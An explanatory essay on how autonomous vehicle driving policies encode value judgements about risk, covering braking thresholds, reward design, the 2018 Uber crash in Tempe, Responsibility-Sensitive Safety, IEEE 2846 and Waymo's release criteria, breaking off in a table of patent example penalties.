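# Value judgements in setting risk tolerance for autonomous vehicle driving policies

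## How a driving policy carries a tolerance for risk

An autonomous vehicle is a car that steers, accelerates and brakes under computer control for some or all of a trip. Its driving policy is the part of the software that uses sensor data to choose the next movement. The policy decides, for example, how short a gap in traffic to accept, how close to pass a cyclist, and how long to wait for someone hesitating at a crosswalk. A car that took no risks could not drive, so every policy accepts some expected harm in exchange for progress, comfort or traffic flow. The level of harm it accepts is its risk tolerance. Facts alone do not settle that level, because setting it requires a value judgement about what matters and how much.

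Early public debate about the ethics of autonomous vehicles mostly concerned the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander must choose who dies. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, called this a distraction because the bystander makes one choice with known consequences, while a car makes a long sequence of choices based on probabilities. For Roff, the morally important design decision is how engineers let the software trade one objective against another.

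### From sensors to a planned path

Driving software divides its work into perception, prediction and planning. Perception combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to locate surrounding objects, estimate their speeds and classify each one, for example as a pedestrian or a vehicle. Prediction estimates where each object may go next. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, says its software works out many possible paths for every road user and treats a cyclist differently from a car. Planning then produces possible paths for the car itself and picks one.

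Current systems separate these jobs less clearly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single large model that predicts what others will do and generates the car's own trajectory. A smaller copy runs on board, and a separate validation layer checks each proposed trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says this layer tests trajectories against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop when one breaks a limit or risks a collision. Every path through a city carries some risk of collision, so this check needs a threshold above which the risk is too high.

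### The braking threshold

The simplest such line concerns braking. Something ahead may be a person stepping into the road, or it may be a drifting plastic bag or a sensor error. Call the probability that the hazard is real p. If the car carries on and the hazard is real, it has missed a hazard, at a cost C_miss. If it brakes hard for nothing, it has raised a false alarm, at a cost C_false. Suppose that braking comes in time to prevent the harm, and that the two correct choices cost nothing. The expected cost of carrying on is then p × C_miss, and the expected cost of braking is (1 − p) × C_false. Braking is the better choice when

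p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false.

Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold p* is 1/1,001, so the car should brake once the probability of a hazard passes about 0.1%. If a missed hazard is only 100 times as bad, p* is 1/101, or about 1%. When the probability is right at the threshold, the car makes 1,000 needless stops for every real hazard in the first case and 100 in the second.

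Better sensors and more data improve the estimate of p, but they cannot determine the ratio of the two harms, because that ratio expresses how bad one outcome is compared with the other. Philosophers call the general problem inductive risk, meaning that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of error would be. The harms also tend to fall on different people. A needless emergency stop jolts the passengers and endangers the driver behind, while a missed hazard may kill a pedestrian.

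Real policies are more complicated than the formula. Braking lightly does little harm if it proves unnecessary, so it can have a much lower threshold than an emergency stop. The harm from braking needlessly and the harm from failing to brake also both change with speed. A large neural network may have no explicit threshold, but it still brakes in some uncertain cases and not in others, and that pattern implies a ratio between the two harms, whether or not anyone chose it.

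### Margins, weights, rewards and examples

Safety margins in space and time work similarly. A car that leaves a cyclist one metre of room relies on the cyclist not to swerve by more than that. Adding half a metre allows for larger and rarer swerves, but the car then waits longer behind the bicycle. Some developers calculate minimum gaps from formal safe-distance rules, but even these rules depend on assumptions about how hard other drivers might brake.

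Planners can also assign a penalty to each thing a path might touch or disturb, and then look for the path with the lowest total. A number of this sort contributed to a collision in May 2024, when an empty Waymo car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo corrected both the software and the map. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, found that such a collision could happen when the map lacked a hard road edge in front of the pole, the pole stood in the car's intended path with nothing else nearby that the car would avoid, and the perception system had given the pole a "low damage score". A judgement about how much an object matters can therefore enter as early as perception, before the planner compares any paths.

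Many newer policies get their priorities from training. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximise a numerical reward written by its designers. The reward might add points for progress and subtract them for collisions, harsh braking or leaving the lane. The relative sizes of these numbers determine how the policy trades safety against its other goals. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) compared several such rewards in simulated traffic of varying density. Policies rewarded only for progress had high accident rates, and adding a term for risk reduced collisions. In dense traffic, it also slightly increased off-road incidents, to 12.8%, which the paper attributes to the tension between keeping a safe distance and finishing the route.

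Designers also affect a policy's tolerance for risk by what they leave out of its reward. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on the map of a real city and traced part of the policies' poor benchmark results to a reward that gave no incentive to stop at stop signs. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies a subtler omission, in which a reward that penalises only collisions gives a near miss the same score as a wide, careful pass. The review also describes designs that vary the penalty according to who or what the car hits, which is a clear value judgement.

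*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that learned by driving among copies of itself. The policy receives its view of the road and a set of coefficients for safety, comfort, lane position and target speed. Changing only these coefficients makes the same network drive cautiously, normally or aggressively. The cautious setting produces fewer collisions but also fewer completed trips. After long training, most of the remaining failures were cases in which the car kept yielding or sat in a deadlock until time ran out.

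Their remedy was to return to an earlier moment, retry the trip in another driving style and train the policy on the retries that worked. To define "worked", the researchers ranked outcomes first by whether the car finished without crashing or leaving the road, then by how many other vehicles had accidents, then by arrival time. They also discarded any retry in which another vehicle had a new accident or had one earlier than in the original run. These rules are sensible, but the researchers had to choose them, and a different team might have ranked harm to others first.

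It is possible to work backwards from a reward to the risk tolerance inside it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did so by comparing three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car simply stays parked. Let s be the chance of a successful trip. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

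score(parked) = s × score(success) + (1 − s) × score(crash).

Suppose a successful trip earns 1 point, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 10. Then s is 10/11, and a policy that crashes on one trip in eleven scores the same as one that never moves. For staying parked to outscore any policy that crashes more than about once in 100,000 trips, the designer would have to make the crash penalty 100,000 times the reward for arriving. The reasoning is the same as for the braking threshold, with staying parked in place of braking.

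Knox and colleagues could apply this test to nine published reward functions. Seven gave the crashing trip a higher score than staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine allowed crashes about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. These reward functions came from academic experiments, one of them in a racing game, so the result doesn't show how safe the cars now on the road are. It is better evidence of how people choose such numbers. All eight research teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by hand until they were satisfied with the resulting behaviour, which can give a policy a risk tolerance that nobody has examined.

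Designers have a practical reason to use lenient crash penalties. If the penalty is too high early in training, a policy that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues agree that this is a problem, but not that it justifies keeping the penalty low. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves, until it reaches the value the designers believe is right.

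A policy's tolerance for risk also depends on its training examples, perhaps the least visible source. In imitation learning, a policy copies recorded human driving and takes on the habits of the recorded drivers. A company can also make its own examples. Waymo uses an automated evaluator, the Critic, to flag "suboptimal" moments in its cars' driving, then generates better alternatives and trains on those. Waymo explains that the Critic flags jerky turns and uncomfortable braking as well as unsafe and unlawful behaviour. Whoever tunes the Critic decides what counts as suboptimal, including whether the next round of training treats a long wait at a crosswalk as a fault or as courteous driving.

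### What changes when nobody supervises

How much a given risk tolerance matters depends on whether a person is watching the road. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Up to Level 2, the technology is driver assistance, so the car may steer and control its speed, but a human driver must watch the road throughout. From Level 3 up, the system does the driving while it is engaged, and a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to correct it.

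The industry never had to specify how much risk was acceptable for driver assistance. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) explains that as long as the driver can overrule the system, the driver's own ability serves as a stand-in for accepted risk. Without a driver, that stand-in is gone. Automotive standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but they do not specify what level of risk is unreasonable for an automated system. European Union rules require the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria.

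Supervision also raises the braking threshold. If an attentive person catches a share q of the hazards that the software misses, the expected cost of a miss falls to (1 − q) × C_miss. With the earlier cost ratio of 1 to 1,000 and a supervisor who catches 99 of every 100 misses, the effective ratio becomes 1 to 10, and the threshold rises from about 0.1% to about 9%. Ignoring a 5% chance of a pedestrian is reasonable with such a supervisor, but reckless with an inattentive one or none. This is one reason to doubt that a driver-assistance system can become driverless through gradual improvement, a route Waymo calls "a false summit".

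### The Tempe crash of 2018

The best-documented case of such a setting going wrong occurred during an early period of testing. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 carrying Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The software was driving while an Uber employee supervised from behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data. The timeline below follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

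| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
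| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds, gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg and at 39 mph when it hit her. For most of the time in between, the fault was in the estimate of p. Each time the software changed its classification of the object, it discarded the object's previous positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. No ratio of costs can make up for a badly wrong probability, although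 a more cautious policy might have slowed for an object it could not identify.

By the last 1.2 seconds, the software had recognised the danger. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second, a feature Uber called "action suppression". During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it used the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

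If the danger remained after the delay, the car would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. At the permitted rate, braking needed 1.4 seconds to build up to the limit of 0.71 g, longer than the time remaining when the software recognised the emergency. That limit was also below the average of 0.92 g that police tests found the car could reach on that stretch of road.

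The worry about false alarms had some basis. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The count does not separate needless braking from ordinary tailgating, but it suggests that C_false should include harm to people in the vehicles behind.

Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have been a second safeguard, but Uber's system disabled it whenever the software was driving. According to Fortune (2018), which reported the board's preliminary findings, Uber did this to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report gives more technical reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The simulated car avoided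 her in 17 and struck her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which somewhat favours Volvo's system, but in a British closed-course test the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

All of this left the operator as the main protection, but she was streaming a television show on a phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and a lack of adequate measures against the complacency that sets in when people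 watch a machine that rarely fails. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The board wrote that the brief delay from action suppression may be reasonable in an experimental system that is bound to make errors, but that combining it with a design that did not brake to soften an impact had removed layers of protection. In terms of the formula, Uber had given heavy weight to false alarms and relied on a supervisor to limit the harm from a miss, without making sure that the supervisor was watching.

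After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the car brake hard to soften an impact, allowed braking to build up four times as fast and kept Volvo's system switched on. The company reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45, so the original fear of false alarms may still have been justified at the speed of the crash.

### Who or what should fix the numbers

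The one-second and 0.71 g values, and the rule against braking hard only to make a collision less severe, were choices made inside a company. Together they set how much danger to people outside the car the company would accept in exchange for fewer needless emergency stops. Every driving policy contains choices of this kind, and people disagree about who or what should make them. One view is that engineers should set the numbers from safety evidence and recognised methods of risk assessment. Another is that the numbers determine who bears risk for whose benefit, so they should follow from ethical principles for sharing risk fairly. A third is that the law and the public should decide, since everyone who uses the road lives with the result. A fourth is that passengers should choose how their own car drives, as human drivers do now.

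## The view that risk tolerance is an engineering question

Engineers already decide how much risk people run from most machines. They decide how strong an airliner's wing must be, for example, and few passengers would want to vote on it. On the engineering view, the makers of driving policies should likewise define safety precisely, measure whether a car meets the definition, and release only software that passes. Less formal methods have a poor record. Knox and colleagues, for example, found hand-tuned rewards that were too lenient on crashes. The designers would probably have noticed this if they had first had to write down the crash rate they would accept.

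Fatal crashes are so rare that it is hard to measure a car's safety by counting them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the human rate at about one fatal crash per million hours of driving. A fleet of automated cars with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of driving for a million hours, or some 30 million miles, without a fatal crash, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of safety. The three researchers, who worked for the driver-assistance company Mobileye, thought society would demand a rate 1,000 times lower. Showing that would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software. They did not think simulation solved the problem, since a simulator that is accurate for one driving policy may still miss how people react to another. They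 proposed proving that the car's decisions are safe instead of counting its crashes.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The model they proposed, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from the duty of care in negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. RSS does not promise that a car will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with traffic on every side, can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. The aim is that the car should never cause a crash, and that it should leave enough room for the reasonable mistakes of others. RSS turns five rules of ordinary good driving into mathematics:

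1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way when others fail to give it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

At every moment, RSS compares the gap between two road users with a minimum safe distance. If the gap is shorter than that, the situation counts as dangerous and RSS prescribes a "proper response". For a following car, this means braking at no less than a set rate after a short response time. Two cars cannot collide without first being in a dangerous situation, and if they do collide, RSS assigns the blame to whichever car failed to respond properly.

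For one car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_rear) − u²/(2b_front).

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The rear car accelerates at a rate of at most a during its response time ρ, then brakes at a rate of at least b_rear. The front car is assumed to brake at a rate of at most b_front. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.

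The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, on the pessimistic assumption that it is still speeding up. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it reaches by then. The formula subtracts the front car's braking distance because that distance gives the rear car more room to stop.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s and a = 2 m/s². Before it brakes, the rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in another 55.1 m, while a front car braking at 8 m/s² stops in 25 m. The minimum gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. If both cars brake at 6 m/s², the minimum gap is 10.25 + 36.75 − 33.3, or about 14 m. The table adds two intermediate cases. Its last column shows how many cars an hour one lane could carry if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

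| Rear car brakes at least (m/s²) | Front car brakes at most (m/s²) | Minimum gap (m) | Gap in seconds | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 40.4 | 2.02 | 1,590 |
| 6 | 10 | 27.0 | 1.35 | 2,250 |
| 6 | 8 | 22.0 | 1.10 | 2,670 |
| 6 | 6 | 13.7 | 0.68 | 3,860 |

The same proof covers every row. It begins with a car that sets off at a safe distance. Whenever the gap becomes too short, the proper response, without a collision, either restores a safe distance or stops the car, and the argument then repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this result for the following-distance rule with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and extended the guarantee to working code.

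The proof does not determine which row to use. Suppose the rear car keeps the 13.7 m gap, and the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² instead of the expected 6. In the worst case, the rear car does everything RSS requires and still hits the car ahead at a closing speed of about 8.6 m/s (19 mph). By the model's definition, the rear car isn't to blame. The value of b_front therefore sets both the following distance and how hard the front car must brake before the rear car is no longer to blame for a crash.

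Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high value for b_front makes the model's assumptions more likely to hold but also makes the car more defensive. If the value were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still, and traffic could not flow. They wanted a policy that people would recognise as careful but would not block the road, and they argued that regulators should set the parameters.

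Other parts of RSS also depend on social expectations. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, RSS requires the car going the wrong way to brake harder, which follows from a view about who has the greater duty to prevent the crash. The researchers reject a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because most societies would find it too cautious. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a formal logic of obligation and permission, describes the RSS line between assertive and aggressive driving as "fundamentally social".

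The guarantee also depends on the car correctly locating everyone around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately, and call for at least two independent systems able to detect any object. A safe-distance rule would have helped little during most of the Uber car's approach to Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, because the software did not place her in the car's path until the last second or two.

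### IEEE 2846 and the behaviour of other people

In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on assumptions like b_front. About 30 companies helped write it, including Waymo, Ford, Uber, Intel and Nvidia, according to Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*. For a set of common situations, the standard lists the movements of other road users on which a safety model must assume a limit. When a car follows another vehicle, the model needs a limit on how hard that vehicle might brake. When a car passes a cyclist, the model needs limits on the cyclist's sideways speed and acceleration.

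The limits are meant to cover whatever is "reasonably foreseeable". In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) defines this as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The overview gives the limits as symbols without numerical values, and the standard's suggested methods for checking a model include no specific pass or fail criteria.

The definition leaves a wide range of pedestrian speeds to choose from. The working group's review of earlier research found that pedestrians reach up to 1.8 m/s when walking, 4 m/s when jogging and 12.4 m/s when running across an intersection. The last is about as fast as any human has ever run. A car would have to drive very slowly through the city if it allowed for that speed beside every pavement, but allowing only for walking would leave it unprepared for a child chasing a ball.

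Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to find the numbers by observation, using drone recordings of just under three hours of traffic on a German university campus. They took the most extreme value of each movement as its limit. In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the vehicle ahead never braked harder than about 2 m/s². German regulation lets an automated car assume that the vehicle ahead will brake at up to 10 m/s². With the other figures in the bottom three rows of the table, the German value gives a gap of 27 m, while a limit of 2 m/s² would allow the cars to drive about a metre apart. For cyclists riding beside a car, the maximum sideways speed in the recordings was zero.

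Those two limits are not a sound basis for building a car, because three quiet hours of data contain few emergencies. The study is better read as a demonstration of a method. More data would capture more emergencies, but it would also include increasingly strange events, and someone would still have to decide which were too rare to plan for.

In practice, the manufacturer chooses the values for a driving policy's safety assumptions unless a regulator has done so. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that IEEE 2846 sets only a minimum list of assumptions and leaves their refinement to regulators or manufacturers. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, offers ways to find and check suitable values, and IEEE has since added lane changes and more types of road user to the standard. According to IEEE's page for the working group,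 the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

Differences in these values between companies also matter. One company's car may follow closely because it assumes that nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s², while the car just ahead, made by another company, may brake at 9 m/s². *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that IEEE 2846 does not ensure that two conforming cars will be safe with each other.

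### How Waymo approves a release

RSS and IEEE 2846 deal with how a car should move among other road users. A company about to release new software also has to consider problems such as failing sensors, hackers and blocked streets. Waymo has described its release procedure in unusual detail. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) sets out the twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo applies before each deployment.

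| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Possible causes of harm in equipment, driving and operations | A risk target for each cause |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and what would follow | A grid of possibility against impact |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets each written requirement | A measurable test for each requirement |
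| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start | A reference driver, with minimum scores for each group of scenarios |
| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each level of severity | Adjusted human crash rates and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules | Minimum scores and target rates |
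| Vulnerable road users | Driving close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Targets that vary with context |
| High-severity assessment | Situations that could cause serious injury | Coverage of known situations, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible result | A decision on every bug in scope |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | A "very low" risk level, with deadlines for anything above it |
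| Field safety | New problems in the working fleet | Regular review, with power to suspend the service |

The sixth criterion is the most relevant to driving style. Under it, a car that stops or drives slowly without good reason counts as a safety problem because it delays others and may cause crashes. Waymo's method therefore limits excessive caution as well as excessive risk, and the balance between them depends on where Waymo sets the two targets.

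No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues call the process a "qualitative aggregation" and explain that a full numerical total of so many different risks isn't currently possible. No criterion formally outranks the others, although a single event has been enough to block a release in the past. Some criteria concern the quality of the company's procedures, such as whether it has finished its hazard analyses, rather than the car's driving.

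Approval passes through three levels. A named owner for each method recommends targets and reports on how the release performed against them. A steering committee of senior managers and technical leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board can also approve a release with conditions, such as excluding dense fog, starting with part of the fleet, capping total mileage, or allowing more miles in one city than in another. A mileage cap limits the total number of crashes the company should expect, but it does not lower the risk that each trip poses to the people the vehicle passes.

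A separate team at Waymo writes the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and another Waymo employee checks it for bias.

Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to move them once the results are in. Outsiders can learn what kinds of benchmarks it uses, and other Waymo papers describe some in detail, including the reference driver, a model of an unimpaired person who is watching the road. But the 2025 paper does not give the targets themselves, including the minimum passing scores, the tolerated rate of stranded cars and the targets for driving near pedestrians. One criterion has a cut-off for how common a dangerous situation must be to get priority, and the paper prints it as "X%".

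Favarò and colleagues write that industry and regulators will eventually have to agree on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. They don't seem close to agreeing. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, which summarizes the method for general readers, acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that its cars are ready.

### Positive risk balance and unreasonable risk

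There are two competing general standards for "safe enough". One is positive risk balance, under which an automated car passes if it causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) expresses the test in injuries and deaths, and compares the automated car with a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle. The test is appealing because it is easy to explain and, if it is met, fewer people get hurt.

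Comparing automated cars with human drivers still requires several choices. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) observes that companies usually count deaths but could also count injuries and property damage. The comparison might be with all human drivers or only with sober ones, and a car could be safer than the average driver but not the average sober driver. The comparison should also involve similar roads, because a national average includes places where the automated cars never go.

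Absence of unreasonable risk does not in itself depend on a comparison with human drivers, but it requires a way to decide which risks are unreasonable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) notes that UN and EU rules use a competent and careful driver as the benchmark. This brings the standard closer to a comparison with human drivers. The industry standard ISO 26262 refers instead to "valid societal moral concepts".

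An invented example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose human drivers in a city kill ten people a year, seven in cars and three on foot, and automated cars doing the same driving would kill five, all on foot. The total has halved, so the risk balance is positive, but pedestrian deaths have risen from three to five, and many people would call that unreasonable. Koopman and Widen, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, include this kind of risk transfer among their reasons for rejecting "safer than a human driver" as a sufficient test. They also object that a good average could hide negligent driving in particular situations.

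In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) explain that car makers usually assess one hazard at a time and treat the vehicle as safe if no single risk is unreasonable. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add the risks up. A car could therefore pass the assessment for each of several hundred small hazards and still do more harm in total than a human driver.

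A company can apply both tests, and Waymo's criteria include a comparison with human crash rates. The technical specification *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, published by the standards body ISO in 2025, likewise treats a numerical risk balance as one example of an acceptance criterion. Using both tests catches more problems than using either alone but requires setting more thresholds.

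### Where judgement enters

Many of the questions in this process are factual. Engineers can measure how quickly a car responds and how hard it can brake. They can estimate how often other drivers brake at 6, 8 or 10 m/s², predict crash rates with a stated margin of error, and check whether a proof is valid. The engineering view is right about these questions, and voting would be a bad way to answer them.

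People supply a different sort of value from outside, such as the list of harms that count. ISO 26262 covers physical harm to people, while UL 4600, a safety standard written for autonomous vehicles, adds damage to property and the environment and the injury or death of animals. This choice can change the assessment of a real fleet. Koopman and Widen say that San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. None definitely led to an injury, so a count limited to physical harm to people would miss them, although a stationary car that blocks a fire engine plainly endangers someone.

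Another value judgement is where to set the cut-off. With enough data on braking, engineers could replace the question "what should b_front be?" with "how often may the rule fail?" The second question is better because people can understand the answer, but the data do not supply that answer. The Mobileye researchers, for example, based their target of one fatal crash per billion hours on what they thought society would accept, using airbags and aviation standards as a guide. Someone who wanted fewer deaths sooner might accept a much less demanding target, as long as the cars were still safer than human drivers.

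Weighing the results against one another also requires judgement. If a new release is expected to cause fewer crashes but strand more cars in traffic, Waymo's twelve criteria do not determine whether to approve it, so the Safety Board has to decide. Under UL 4600, a system is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable, and the safety case, which the manufacturer normally writes, defines what is acceptable.

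Many engineers would agree with most of this. Salem and colleagues leave the choice of acceptance criteria outside their own task because it requires negotiation across society. In an earlier Waymo paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) write that the definition of safety rests on public consensus about acceptable risk. These engineers defend their approach on the grounds that it makes the choice visible and open to change. Salem and colleagues argue that an explicit account of risk lets a company compare its car with whatever criteria society settles on, and helps it explain the result to people who do not share its idea of safety.

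The following-distance formula supports this view. A regulator who thought 13.7 m too close could raise b_front from 6 to 8 m/s². The minimum gap would grow to 22 m, the lane would carry about 30% fewer cars at that speed, and the proof would still hold. People at a public hearing could understand both the benefit and the drawback. A neural network trained on human driving has no such number to adjust, so its makers might have to retrain and retest it to get the same change. They could also keep the network and check its plans with RSS, since its rules apply to any kind of planner.

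The defence is weaker for a whole car than for a single formula. A parameter is open to public revision only if the public knows its value, and Waymo has kept most of its targets private. Even if it published them all, nobody outside the company could work out how much risk it accepts overall, because the last step is a judgement by its Safety Board. There may be good reasons for that, since no one has found a sound way to reduce twelve such different assessments to one number. But pedestrians then have to trust the board's judgement of what is reasonable.

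## The view that it is an ethical question about who bears risk

A regulator and a manufacturer could agree on how much harm a fleet of cars may cause and still disagree about who should suffer it. A Google patent from 2014 describes an automated car in the middle lane of a freeway, between a large truck and a small car. The automated car moves away from the truck and closer to the small car. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, observes that over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes as a result than drivers of small cars, who never agreed to this. Goodall thinks the manoeuvre may be legal but seems unfair.

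People who treat risk tolerance as an ethical question think such cases are typical of driving, because many manoeuvres make one person a little safer and another a little less safe. They therefore think the numbers in a driving policy should follow from principles for sharing risk fairly. However, a car's behaviour alone does not show which principle it is following. Goodall assumes that the car moves towards the small car because a crash with it would do less damage overall. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes the same patent as a way for the automated car to protect itself.

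### Moral choices in ordinary driving

Most drivers can't remember making a moral decision at the wheel. Goodall thinks this is because they look for life-and-death choices and overlook the small ones. A driver who swerves slightly to avoid a jaywalker accepts some danger to protect a stranger, usually by instinct. A car's position in its lane, the room it leaves a pedestrian and its distance from the vehicle ahead also carry some risk of a crash. With automated cars, somebody has to make these choices in software, perhaps years in advance.

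Software also needs more precise instructions than people do. An instructor can tell a learner to slow down at a crosswalk where a parked van blocks the view, and the learner will judge how much from the time of day, the neighbourhood and the car behind. A driving policy has to turn "slow down" into a particular speed. Developers could avoid specifying that speed by having the policy copy human drivers, but it would then also copy any unfairness in whom those drivers yield to.

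The number of cars that share the same software also matters. One person who turns left through slightly small gaps in oncoming traffic will probably never cause a crash by doing so. But if a fleet makes a million left turns a day, and a setting that accepts smaller gaps adds one crash per hundred million turns, that setting causes between three and four extra crashes a year, and whoever chose it could have predicted them.

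Goodall recommends handling such choices through risk management, which multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability and compares the totals, so it requires a common scale. In 2015, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30, so one life was worth about 700,000 hours. By those figures, slowing down at a crosswalk, which delays one passenger by one second, is worthwhile if it prevents more than one death in about 2.5 billion crossings.

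Another Google patent applies the method to a car waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give the car a better view but expose it to several dangers. The patent's numbers are only examples.

| Possible result of moving left | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
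| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses its present camera view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| The car loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

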